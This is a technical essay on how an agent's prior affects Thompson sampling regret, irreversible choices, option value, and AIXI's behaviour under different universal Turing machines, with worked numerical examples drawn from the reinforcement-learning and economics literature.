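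The loss can grow as H², as this example shows. One of a million boxes pays 1 every time the agent picks it, and the others pay nothing. The agent can also pick a ledger, which pays nothing but shows which box pays. The agent's prior gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.999, spread evenly over the boxes. It gives the remaining 0.001 to a second hypothesis, in which all the boxes are empty and the ledger pays 1. A Thompson sampler with this prior picks the ledger only when it draws the second hypothesis. After that it knows which box pays and collects 1 per round. Over H = 100 rounds it earns about 4.8 on average. A Thompson sampler that gives the second hypothesis no weight never picks the ledger and earns about 0.005 on average by guessing boxes. The two priors are 0.001 apart in total variation (TV), and the difference in reward is close to H² · TV/2, which is 5.

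Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for every n, some pair of priors has a gap of about nH² · TV/2 when average rewards lie between 0 and 1, provided there are enough options and rounds and the priors are close enough. This is a quarter of their upper limit, so no limit of the same form can improve on theirs by more than a factor of four.

A Bayes-optimal agent with either prior works out what the information in the ledger is worth, so it opens the ledger in the first round and earns about 99. The Thompson sampler doesn't consider that value, and it finds the box only because a small error in its beliefs leads it to open the ledger. Removing that error makes its prior more accurate but, if the ledger never pays, makes its results worse.

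The extra factor of H matters to anyone who estimates a prior from experience. Simchowitz and colleagues consider an agent that faces a series of related tasks and uses the early ones to learn which prior the tasks come from. For options that either give a reward or don't, with a standard family of priors, getting within ε of the right prior in TV takes a number of tasks that grows as 1/ε². The limit for Thompson sampling guarantees that the loss per task stays below a fixed amount if ε shrinks as 1/H², which takes a number of tasks proportional to H⁴. For a planner, ε need only shrink as 1/H, so the number of tasks grows as H². These numbers are sufficient, and real problems may need far fewer.

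Their simulations also show that an agent can perform much worse if it gets only part of the prior right. In one, each task had ten rounds and six options, in two groups of three whose payoffs moved together within each group. A Thompson sampler that learned both the average payoffs and these correlations from 5,000 exploratory tasks performed almost as well as one that knew the prior. A sampler that learned only the averages levelled off well below that.

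### When one hypothesis is true

The limits above average over the agent's prior, which may give the true hypothesis very little weight. Liu and Li instead calculate the regret of Thompson sampling under a single true hypothesis, for an agent with two options and two hypotheses. Let p be the prior weight of the true one. They assume that no single observation can multiply the odds by more than a fixed factor. Over H rounds, the worst-case regret then grows in proportion to

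√(H/p) when p is small

√((1 − p) · H) when p is close to 1

They also construct problems in which Thompson sampling does this badly, apart from constant factors, so neither rate can improve.

For small p, Liu and Li use a noisy version of the two-option problem. The unknown option gives a reward with probability ½ + Δ under the true hypothesis and ½ − Δ under its rival, while the known option gives one with probability ½. A Thompson sampler starts by trying the unknown option with probability p, so at that rate it makes about pH trials in H rounds. Each trial adds about 8Δ² to the log-odds of the truth on average. Liu and Li set Δ to 1/√(8pH), which makes the total evidence about 1. That is too little to overcome a small prior weight, so the agent loses Δ in expected reward in most rounds, or roughly √(H/(8p)) in total.

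With p = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, Δ is 0.035 and the loss is around 350. If p falls to 0.0001, Δ rises to 0.35 and the loss to around 3,500, so a weight a hundred times smaller makes the worst-case loss ten times larger. In prediction, the limit on the number of bad forecasts grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. A forecaster receives evidence at every step, but a Thompson sampler receives evidence about an option only when it tries that option, and it seldom tries one it considers unpromising.

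Even so, Thompson sampling's regret per round shrinks to zero as H grows, for any positive p. A Bayes-optimal agent below the threshold loses the same amount at every step if the unknown option is good. When the prior is slightly wrong, Thompson sampling can therefore lose more than a Bayes-optimal agent on average over the right prior, but it does not stop trying an option that it still thinks might be the best.

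Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general. They mention adding exploration to make it less sensitive to its prior, but leave open whether the modified rule would still benefit from a good prior.

### Approximate posteriors

New evidence can outweigh a small error in an agent's prior, but if the agent computes its posterior only roughly, the error may recur at every step. My Phan, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Justin Domke showed in 2019 that even a small, constant error in computing the posterior can make Thompson sampling's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

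A small error in an agent's weights can make it explore too little or too much. Suppose a program rounds every weight below 0.01 down to zero. An agent that gives the unknown option a weight of 0.009 will then never try it, although exact Thompson sampling would try it within about 111 steps on average. If the option is good, the agent loses 0.5 at every step. If the program instead keeps every weight at 0.01 or above, the agent will keep trying a bad option once in a hundred steps, long after the evidence has shown that it is bad. Phan and her colleagues found that for some kinds of error, a small amount of forced exploration fixes the problem of exploring too little. It can't help an agent that already explores too much.

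More recent work drops the explicit prior altogether. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, use a sequence model, a program that learns from past tasks to predict the next outcome given the outcomes so far. Before each choice, the agent has the model fill in every outcome that it has not seen, one after another, for all options and all rounds. It takes the option with the highest average in the completed table and then throws the table away. If the model's predictions are exactly right, the agent chooses each option with the posterior probability that it is the best, which is Thompson sampling. Its average regret per round, over the distribution of tasks, is then at most

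√(|A| · ln|A| / (2T))

where |A| is the number of options and T the number of rounds. For ten options this is 0.11 after 1,000 rounds and 0.011 after 100,000.

To decide whether an unknown option is worth trying, an agent needs to predict more than the next outcome. Suppose that under one model the option pays every time with probability 0.092 and otherwise never pays, while under another it pays at random in 9.2 per cent of rounds. Both models make the same forecast for the first round, but the option is worth trying only under the first model, because only there does a payment reveal anything about later rounds. After a payment, the first model predicts another with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.092, so training has to score models on whole sequences to tell them apart. Cai and colleagues report that methods that sample a single next outcome and act on it can have regret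 that grows linearly, and eventually do much worse than simple algorithms that use no such model.

No trained model is exact. Cai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the agent's regret, averaged over the tasks, in terms of the model's prediction error on past data. The effect of this error on total regret grows at worst linearly with the number of rounds, so the bound on regret per round need not go to zero, however long the task lasts. They contrast this with the quadratic growth in Simchowitz and colleagues' result, but that result compares Thompson sampling under two priors, while theirs compares the agent with the best single option in hindsight. Their bound does not conflict with the ledger example, because with a million boxes and 100 rounds, even the bound for an exact model is far above 1 per round, the most that anyone can lose.

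*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to choices that depend on who is being served, such as which news article to show a reader. Here too, the model affects the limit on regret only through its prediction loss on past data. The basic version assumes that the past data include the outcome of every option in every round. This assumption removes much of the difficulty, because data from an agent that always took the known option would contain nothing about the unknown one. The paper also describes a way to learn from partial records.

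### When the truth is not on the list

If the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, the martingale that Liu and Li found keeps the hypothesis's weight from falling to zero. A Thompson sampler therefore never stops trying the option that is best under the true hypothesis. If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, this guarantee doesn't hold, and the prior can determine which mistake the agent ends up making.

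Suppose the left option pays with probability 0.5 and the right one with probability 0.9. The agent considers only two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Left option pays | Right option pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Each hypothesis is correct about the option it recommends (left for A, right for B) and wrong about the other. Playing left therefore supports A, by 0.22 in log-odds per play on average, and playing right supports B, by 1.15. When a Thompson sampler's weight on B is below about 0.16, it plays left so often that its beliefs drift toward A on average. Above 0.16, they drift toward B. Random outcomes can move the weight across this threshold in either direction. If the sampler settles on A, it plays left in all but finitely many rounds and loses 0.4 in each, while its forecasts for the left option are exactly correct.

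In other cases the agent never settles on one option. Suppose both options pay with probability 0.5, and each hypothesis gives the option it recommends a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.5. Whichever option the agent chooses then pays less often than expected, which supports the rival hypothesis, so the agent switches back and forth forever. In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko described a monopolist with this problem, whose prices cycle because its model of demand is wrong. If there were also a third option known to pay 0.6 every time, the agent would never take it, because it would always expect at least 0.65 from one of the other two. It would earn 0.1 less per round on average than the third option pays, whatever positive weights its prior gave the two hypotheses.

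## Choices that cannot be undone

The agents in the previous section lose by neglecting a good option or by taking a poor one too often, and each mistake loses them at most one step's reward. Starting a faulty machine is worse, because nothing the owner learns afterwards can restore the machine. Convergence theorems offer little protection here because they limit how often two agents disagree, but not how much reward a disagreement can lose them.

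### Counting mistakes

Many guarantees in learning theory rest on a count. They show that an agent errs, or that two agents disagree, on at most N steps, and multiply N by C, the most that one step can cost:

total loss on those steps ≤ N · C

The agent that gave the truth a weight of 2^(−10) had a disagreement budget of about 347 bad forecasts. If each one loses the agent at most 1 unit of reward, the total loss is at most 347. That is about 3.5 per cent of the reward available over 10,000 steps at 1 per step, and 0.03 per cent over a million steps. But if one step can lose the agent everything it would have earned afterwards, C is as large as all that future reward, and the limit on the total loss is useless even when N is 1.

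Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that an agent can recover from any error. Liaw and Plaut (2025) drop that assumption in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In their model, an agent meets a new situation in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is never above 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The reward from acting can fall by at most L for each unit of distance from a familiar situation. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, then for some reward functions, always acting in the first round is enough to give an algorithm infinite expected regret.

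Paul Christiano, in *Low Stakes Alignment*, turns the same point into a distinction between kinds of situation. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, so that only its average behavior over long periods matters. Formally, let U(t, y) be the expected utility if the system produces output y at step t and behaves well at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of a single output can make to U, and k the number of steps it takes to retrain the system on what has happened. The goal is then a total utility over T decisions that falls short of a well-behaved system's by no more than a constant times

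ρ · k · √T

With ρ, k and the constant all equal to 1, the shortfall is at most 100 over 10,000 decisions and 1,000 over a million, so the limit grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If a single decision can lose as much as all T decisions could gain, ρ equals T and the limit is larger than the most the agent could lose.

Because U assumes good behavior at every later step, ρ measures only the damage that good behavior cannot repair. A serious mistake that the system can fix the next day leaves ρ small. Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and handling catastrophes, and starts with low stakes partly because he does not quite know how to formulate the other part. He does not claim that low stakes are safe. If people cannot understand what a system is doing, their situation can deteriorate through thousands of individually minor decisions.

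### Guarantees that count ruin as success

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some guarantees appear to avoid the problem because they compare the agent with the best policy from whatever state it has reached. By this measure, an agent in Hell has no regret, since every action there is equally bad.

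Asymptotic optimality guarantees that an agent's expected future reward approaches the best still available to it, so an agent caught in a trap can satisfy it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) remark in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". They also prove that asymptotically optimal agents tend to end up in traps. Suppose an agent satisfies the strong form of the guarantee in every computable environment, and its actual environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. For example, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. This happens because the agent can never stop checking whether some untried course of action has become the best one.

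Exploration kept the Thompson sampler in the previous section from giving up on a good option, but it is dangerous when an option can destroy something. Suppose a Thompson sampler can start the machine at any step and is 99.9 per cent sure that the machine is faulty. It learns nothing while the machine is off, so its probability of starting the machine stays at 0.001 per step. It takes 1,000 steps on average to start the machine, and doing so almost certainly destroys it.

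*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the discount function meets a certain condition and the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. If the agent cannot recover, its regret can grow at a constant rate even when it knows the environment and follows the optimal policy for its discount function. For example, an owner might value each step's earnings at 0.9 times those of the step before. Running a machine gently earns 0.05 per step forever, which is worth 0.5 to this owner, while wrecking it earns a single payment of 1. The owner therefore wrecks it, and from then on earns 0.05 less per step than someone who kept the machine running.

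### Agreement that comes too late

If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, 0.99ⁿ of the total value remains after n steps. The first 69 steps therefore hold half of the value, and the first 347 hold about 97 per cent. An agent can stay within its limit of 347 bad forecasts and still make all of them during the steps that hold nearly all the value.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent gives that hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−10) and gives the rest to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each flip adds about 0.02 to the log-odds of the truth on average, so the agent needs about 340 flips before it considers the two hypotheses equally likely. Until shortly before then, it forecasts heads with a probability near 0.6. Afterwards it would agree with an agent that had the right prior, but by then only 3 per cent of the value is left.

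These shares are measured from the first step. Cohen and colleagues define an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps after which only a small share ε of its remaining value is left. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the horizon is 299 steps at every age. A choice at step 10,000 affects less than 10⁻⁴³ of the value as seen from step 1, so a bound on value at the start barely constrains it, but an agent that reaches step 10,000 can still lose the value of its whole horizon. Some discount rules make an agent more patient as it ages. If step t has weight 1/t², the horizon at step t is about 19t steps, so an older agent can wait longer for the same evidence.

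### Waiting for evidence

When the owner can test the machine cheaply, waiting removes most of the sensitivity to the prior. Suppose again that a sound machine always passes a test and a faulty one passes half the time. Each test takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the owner plans to start the machine after n passes and to leave it off after any failure, the plan is worth

0.99ⁿ · [(1 − p) − 99p/2ⁿ]

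| Tests before starting | Value for the bolder agent | Value for the warier agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.920 | 0.915 |
| 10 | 0.895 | 0.893 |

Six tests are best for both agents, so they now behave identically. Even an agent that begins at p = 0.5 makes the same final choice if the machine keeps passing, though it runs 13 tests first. Thresholds still exist, but each now separates plans that differ by a single test. The threshold between six and seven tests is near p = 0.0126, and agents at 0.012 and 0.013 would each lose less than 0.001 by following the other's plan.

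Economists call what the owner gains by waiting an option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version with two periods, in which the owner can develop the land now or keep it and decide later. Development is irreversible. Let b(0) and b(1) be the later benefits of preserving the land and of developing it, which the owner will learn before the second period. The option value is

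OV = E[max(b(0), b(1))] − max(E[b(0)], E[b(1)])

Quasi-option value, the value of being able to use later information by delaying an irreversible choice, is never negative, because free information never lowers expected utility. Fisher and Hanemann prove that, when the choice is to develop all the land or none of it, an owner who expects to learn develops in the first period only if an owner who expects to learn nothing would too.

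Their partly hypothetical example is a tract in Mexico that contains a wild relative of maize, from which breeders might develop a perennial crop. The expected future benefit is $3.11 billion from development and $0.76 billion from preservation, and the option value is $0.33 billion. A planner who ignored learning would develop the land for any immediate advantage, while one who accounted for it would require an advantage of more than $0.33 billion.

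If the owner could find out for certain before the second period whether the machine is faulty, the option value would be 0.891 for the bolder agent and 0.989 for the warier one. Both are far larger than the 0.10 by which each agent prefers its own immediate choice.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a rule for when to stop waiting. An investor should commit only if

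cost of delay > (chance that news will reveal a mistake) · (expected size of that mistake)

If there is time for only one test, the bolder agent gives it a 0.0045 probability of revealing a fault, which would save 99, so the right-hand side is about 0.45. If the loss from the delay is smaller than that, both agents run the test. If the loss is 0.5, they again make opposite choices, with the bolder agent starting the machine at once and the warier one leaving it off.

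When an agent can either make an irreversible choice now or wait, the good news it might receive later does not affect which it should do. Bernanke shows that an investment with a small positive expected return may be worth making immediately while one with an enormous expected return is worth deferring, because only the second may soon turn out to be a mistake. The prior weights that matter most for such an agent are therefore those of the hypotheses that would make it regret committing.

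### When waiting does not help

The chance to invest may expire, as in Bernanke's model, where the project becomes unavailable after a final period. In that period the investor gains nothing by waiting and decides by expected return alone. If the machine's owner has to decide today, the bolder and the warier agent choose as they did at the start.

Waiting also fails if the agent can learn only by committing. Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the owner learns does not depend on whether the land is developed. That assumption suits their example, where botanists learn about the wild maize by studying it, but not the previous section's choice between a known and an unknown option, where only a trial produces evidence.

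Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy. Delaying emissions controls avoids unrecoverable spending that may prove unnecessary, but it also allows irreversible warming. Neither course is therefore safe by default, and how long to delay depends on the weight the planner gives to each kind of damage.

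Preferences can also weaken the case for keeping options open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the tendency to hold back from irreversible investment does not hold when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Uncertainty is also a reason to wait only if useful information is coming. Bernanke notes that uncertainty that will not shrink soon has no effect on the decision.

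### A fault that appears only at full power

Suppose now that the fault appears only at full power, and that every test uses low power. A faulty machine then always passes, as a sound one does, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the agent's log-odds. After 1,000 passes, the bolder agent still gives a fault a probability of 0.009 and starts the machine, while the warier agent still gives it 0.011 and does not. With the ordinary fault, 1,000 passes would have divided both agents' odds of a fault by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

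A Bayes-optimal agent would skip these tests. The bolder agent would start the machine immediately, and the warier one would never start it and so never learn whether it was right.

The general condition is that two hypotheses ν and μ give the same probability to everything the agent could observe before the choice, whichever tests it runs. Then, for any such evidence x,

w(ν | x) / w(μ | x) = w(ν) / w(μ)

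Evidence can still raise or lower the weights of ν and μ relative to other hypotheses. But once the evidence has eliminated the others, the prior alone determines whether the agent takes the action that is best under ν or the one that is best under μ. Leike and Hutter use such a hypothesis, which no observation can separate from its rivals, to build a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI.

Very weak evidence can be nearly as useless as none. If a faulty machine fails one low-power test in 100,000, the warier agent needs about 9,600 passes before its probability of a fault falls below the threshold. With one test per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that delay would shrink the discounted payoff from a sound machine by a factor of about 10⁴².

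Liaw and Plaut prove a matching result for agents without a prior. Suppose that in each of T rounds the agent faces a situation at distance T from the familiar one, and that it could be in either of two worlds. In the good world, acting always gives a reward of 1. In the bad world, it gives 1 − LT, a loss that grows with T. An agent that abstains observes the same thing in both worlds. If it acts even once in the bad world, it loses LT − 1, and if it never acts in the good world, it forgoes T. So no algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than T in both worlds.

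Both papers also describe assumptions under which learning becomes possible again. Plaut and colleagues' agent can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar states. Its shortfall against the mentor per step and the share of steps on which it asks both go to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. An owner could likewise ask an engineer who has run the same model at full power. The engineer's report would provide evidence that low-power tests can't, but the engineer had to take the risk to get it.

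Liaw and Plaut instead assume that rewards change gradually. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. For situations drawn independently from any fixed distribution, its regret per round goes to zero. The machine's owner could try something similar by raising the power in small steps. But this works only if danger grows gradually with power, which isn't true of a fault that appears abruptly at full power. An owner who rules out such faults has given the undetectable fault a weight of zero.

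### Whose stakes are small

Before acting, the bolder and the warier agent each expect, by their own priors, to lose only 0.10 by copying the other. By that measure, their disagreement hardly matters.

It is also correct for someone who faces many independent cases. If 1.1 per cent of machines are faulty and a company starts 1,000 of them, it gains about 989 from the sound ones and loses about 1,089 on the faulty ones, an average loss of 0.10 per machine. Simchowitz and colleagues have this kind of repetition in mind when they bound the loss from a wrong prior. One of their examples is a news website that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a visitor leaves. The site can't correct its prior in that time, but a poor recommendation to one visitor does little harm, and the losses average out over all visitors.

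If the thousand machines share a design and are therefore all sound or all faulty, the expected loss is still 0.10 per machine, but this average does not show the 0.011 probability of losing 99,000 at once.

The bound on regret, 2R · TV, also grows with the range of payoffs, R. For priors at a TV distance of 0.002, it is 4,000 when payoffs span a million. Suppose that starting a working machine gains 1 and starting a faulty one loses a million. An agent that gives a fault a probability of one in ten million expects to gain 0.9 by starting the machine, while an agent that gives it a probability of 0.002 expects to lose about 2,000.

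Other people may also bear the loss. A neighbor who thinks the original machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and who would share the owner's gains and losses, expects to lose 49 when the bolder agent starts it. The agent's estimate of its regret omits this expected loss because it uses only the agent's prior.

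## How the choice of universal machine changes what AIXI does

AIXI gives positive weight to every computable environment, so it never rules out the true environment if that environment is computable. But it also gives weight to every hypothesis like the fault at full power, which it can't distinguish from rival hypotheses without taking the risky action. How much weight these hypotheses get depends on the universal Turing machine (UTM) used to measure program length, and a bad choice of UTM can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

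### AIXI defined

At step t the agent takes an action a from a finite set and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Write h for the history so far. An environment ν gives a probability ν(e | ha) to each percept after history h and action a. The value of taking a and then following policy π is

V(π, ν | ha) = Σ ν(e | ha) · [γ(t) · r + Γ(t+1) · V(π, ν | hae)] / Γ(t)

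where the sum runs over the percepts, γ(t) is the discount weight of step t and Γ(t) is the total weight from step t onward. AIXI does not know the true environment, so it uses the mixture

ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν

and takes the action a with the largest value of

max over π of V(π, ξ | ha)

If two actions tie, it may take either. The discount weights apart, AIXI's behavior therefore depends only on the weights in ξ.

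The sum includes every environment whose probabilities an algorithm can approach from below. In some of these environments, the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to less than 1, and one can read the shortfall as the chance that the environment ends. Leike and Hutter call a prior universal if it gives every environment in this class a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. A universal prior stays universal if part of its weight moves to a single environment in the class, as long as every other environment keeps a fixed positive fraction of its own.

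### What a new machine does to predictions

By the invariance theorem, switching to a UTM that can run the old one's programs through an interpreter of c bits lowers each weight by at most a factor of 2^c. By dominance, each bit of the interpreter then adds, on average, at most 35 forecasts that are off by more than 0.1, however long the sequence. A 100-bit interpreter adds at most about 3,470.

That number can still be large compared with the data at hand. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that for any short sequence and any finite continuation of it, some UTM predicts exactly that continuation. The choice of UTM matters less as the sequence grows, so the treatise suggests putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the data to make the sequence long from the start.

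By the same convergence, the value AIXI expects from its own policy approaches that policy's true value, whatever the UTM. But AIXI chooses actions by comparing this value with the values of actions it doesn't take, which it need not learn. Leike and Hutter show that this comparison can stay wrong forever, so no theorem can limit the UTM's effect on AIXI's actions as the invariance theorem limits its effect on predictions.

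### The dogmatic prior

Take any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button", and any universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that produces percepts with exactly ξ's probabilities as long as the agent does what π prescribes. At the agent's first deviation ν pays 0, and it goes on paying 0 forever. Because π is computable and an algorithm can approach ξ from below, ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments. Now pick a small positive ε and form a new mixture:

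ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

The weights in the mixture ξ′ add up to (1 + ε)/2, which the definition allows, and each environment keeps at least ε/2 times its weight under ξ. An agent using ξ′ therefore still considers every environment in the class possible.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so ν(h) = ξ(h). The posterior weight of ν is then

½ · ν(h) / ξ′(h) = ½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

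and the weight of ξ is ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01 these are 0.990 and 0.0099, and they are the same after a million steps as after one.

If the agent keeps to π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so its value is V(π, ξ | h). If it deviates, ν pays nothing and ξ pays at most 1, so the value of deviating is at most

0 · 1/(1 + ε) + 1 · ε/(1 + ε) = ε/(1 + ε) < ε

Whenever V(π, ξ | h) is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one. With ε = 0.01, deviating from π has a value of at most about 0.0099. An agent that has learned that the left button gives a reward of 0.02 per step will keep pressing it, even if the right button would give 1.

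Such an agent updates correctly and learns to predict the results of its own policy well, but it can do worse than chance. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI with this prior gets a third of the possible reward, while guessing at random would get half on average.

Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI can imitate any computable policy π arbitrarily closely. If each step has 0.99 times the weight of the one before, the steps after the first 459 have less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Only finitely many histories are that short, so one can choose ε small enough that π's expected value exceeds ε after every one of them. AIXI then does what π does for 459 steps, and its value is within 0.01 of π's in any environment.

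In the proof, ν copies the mixture ξ, so the mixture must be in the class of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) removes that requirement. It pairs each environment with a copy that punishes deviations from π, then puts weight 1 − ε on the copies and ε on the original prior. Deviating is then worth at most ε, and the rest of the argument still holds.

### How far apart the two machines are

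Leike and Hutter bound the length of the interpreters between the ordinary UTM, U, and the dogmatic one, U′. Running U′ on U takes at most

K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant

bits, which is short if π is simple. Running U on U′ takes ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ bits, or seven for ε = 0.01. This is one bit too few for the mixture above, because the weight of ξ there is ε/2 = 0.005, which corresponds to 7.6 bits and rounds up to eight. Seven is correct if one rescales the weights to add up to 1, which raises ξ's share to 0.0099. It is also correct for the version with shares ε and 1 − ε.

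Either way, the dogmatic UTM can run any ordinary program with one extra character of text. The two priors are therefore close in program length for every ordinary environment, but they are about 0.99 apart in total variation distance (TV) because almost all the weight has moved to ν. The regret bound, 2R · TV, still holds but is useless at that distance.

### How little weight is enough

A much smaller change in the prior can deter an agent from a modest improvement. Give ν a share δ and leave 1 − δ to ξ. Suppose that under ξ, keeping to π is worth V, while the best plan that deviates now is worth V + g. Under ν, keeping to π is also worth V, but deviating is worth 0. The agent therefore keeps to π if

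(1 − δ) · (V + g) < V

which rearranges to

δ/(1 − δ) > g/V

| Value of keeping to π (V) | Expected gain from deviating (g) | Share of ν that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With V = 0.5 and g = 0.005, giving ν a share of about 1 per cent is enough to keep the agent following π. This lowers the log-weight of every other hypothesis by only 0.014 bits and changes the prior by 0.01 in total variation. Calculated under ξ, the agent's regret is 0.005, within the limit of 0.02. But that expected gain may come from a small chance that another action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and if it does, the agent loses half of the available reward forever. Evidence never corrects the agent's choice, because the share of ν stays at δ while the agent follows π.

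A threat can have an opposite of about the same complexity, an environment that copies ξ until the agent deviates from π and then pays 1 forever. If a UTM gives the threat and the promise a share δ each, the agent keeps to π only if

(1 − 2δ) · g < δ · (2V − 1)

At V = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0, so the threats and promises cancel and the agent explores as it would have without them. At V = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, they deter the agent from deviating for any gain up to about 0.008, because it has more to lose than to win. Below V = 0.5 they encourage it to deviate, so a UTM must give more weight to threats than to promises to hold the agent back.

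### Machines that disable the agent

Leike and Hutter's other construction, the indifference prior, leaves AIXI with no reason to prefer any action. It assumes an agent that has two actions and cares only about its first m steps. The modified UTM reads the first m bits of every program as a key and runs the rest on the original UTM, but it swaps the two actions at step k whenever the kth bit of the key is 1. All m-bit keys have the same weight, so to the agent it is as if a fair coin decided at each step whether to swap its actions. The probabilities of the first m percepts are then the same whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behavior depends on how it breaks ties.

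This UTM is much further from an ordinary one than the dogmatic UTM is. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, where m is the agent's horizon, and it needs m extra bits to run an ordinary program. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead therefore requires a 1,000-bit change to the UTM, which is why Leike and Hutter call this UTM unnatural. The result also fails if the agent's horizon grows while the UTM stays the same.

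*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a change to the UTM that alters an agent's behavior without changing its prior. The agent is AIXItl, Hutter's computable substitute for the uncomputable AIXI, and it considers only programs that come with a formal proof that they never overstate their own value. The altered UTM also searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the altered UTM gives the same output as the original for every program. But a proof about a program's value would now have to establish that arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. No program passes the test, so AIXItl has no policy to follow.

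### Intelligence scores

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure the intelligence of a policy by its average value across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition if the score and the agent use the same UTM. No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0.

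Leike and Hutter show how much the score depends on the UTM. Let ν now be an environment in which the first action decides everything: action α leads to a reward of 1 forever and action β to 0 forever. Form the mixture

0.999 · ν + 0.001 · ξ

Every deterministic policy that starts with α scores above 0.999, and every one that starts with β scores below 0.001, however well it does in the other environments. The shares of those environments have fallen by a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits. If the AIXI built on ξ starts with β, that change is enough to give it one of the lowest possible scores.

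Changing the universal Turing machine that defines the intelligence measure can give any particular AIXI a low score. It can also bring the score of any computable policy, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the measure stays fixed and the agent changes instead, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. For any policy π and any rival, some environment leads both to the point where they first choose different actions, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the policy takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

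### A limit that no machine removes

A dogmatic prior is a bad choice, but Laurent Orseau had already shown in 2010 that no fixed prior makes a Bayes-optimal agent asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) records that Hutter had conjectured the opposite for AIXI, at least for its average performance over time.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with a small prior. One action always pays ½. The other pays 0 before some step i and 1 from then on, and the agent gives probability ½ to its never paying and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each possible i. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. At the start, trying the doubtful action once is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent explores. Suppose that it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. Its probability that the action never pays is then 102/103,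 and another try at any later step is worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

So the agent never tries again. If the action starts to pay at step 101, the agent misses half the available reward forever.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents Orseau's proof, which uses an environment μ where one action always gives reward ½ and exploring means going without reward for nearly the whole effective horizon. If a Bayes-optimal agent explored infinitely often in μ, it would eventually predict, correctly, that its policy's value was close to zero at those moments. But μ is deterministic, so observations from μ never lower the agent's weight on μ below the prior weight w(μ), and the agent can always expect at least w(μ)/2 from its best plan. It must therefore stop exploring after some step t₀. Another environment behaves like μ until t₀ and then changes so that exploring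 leads to full reward. The agent doesn't explore there either, so its value stays ½ below the best available. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

For every prior, there is some environment in which the agent stops exploring too soon. A better universal machine can make such environments improbable but can't eliminate them.

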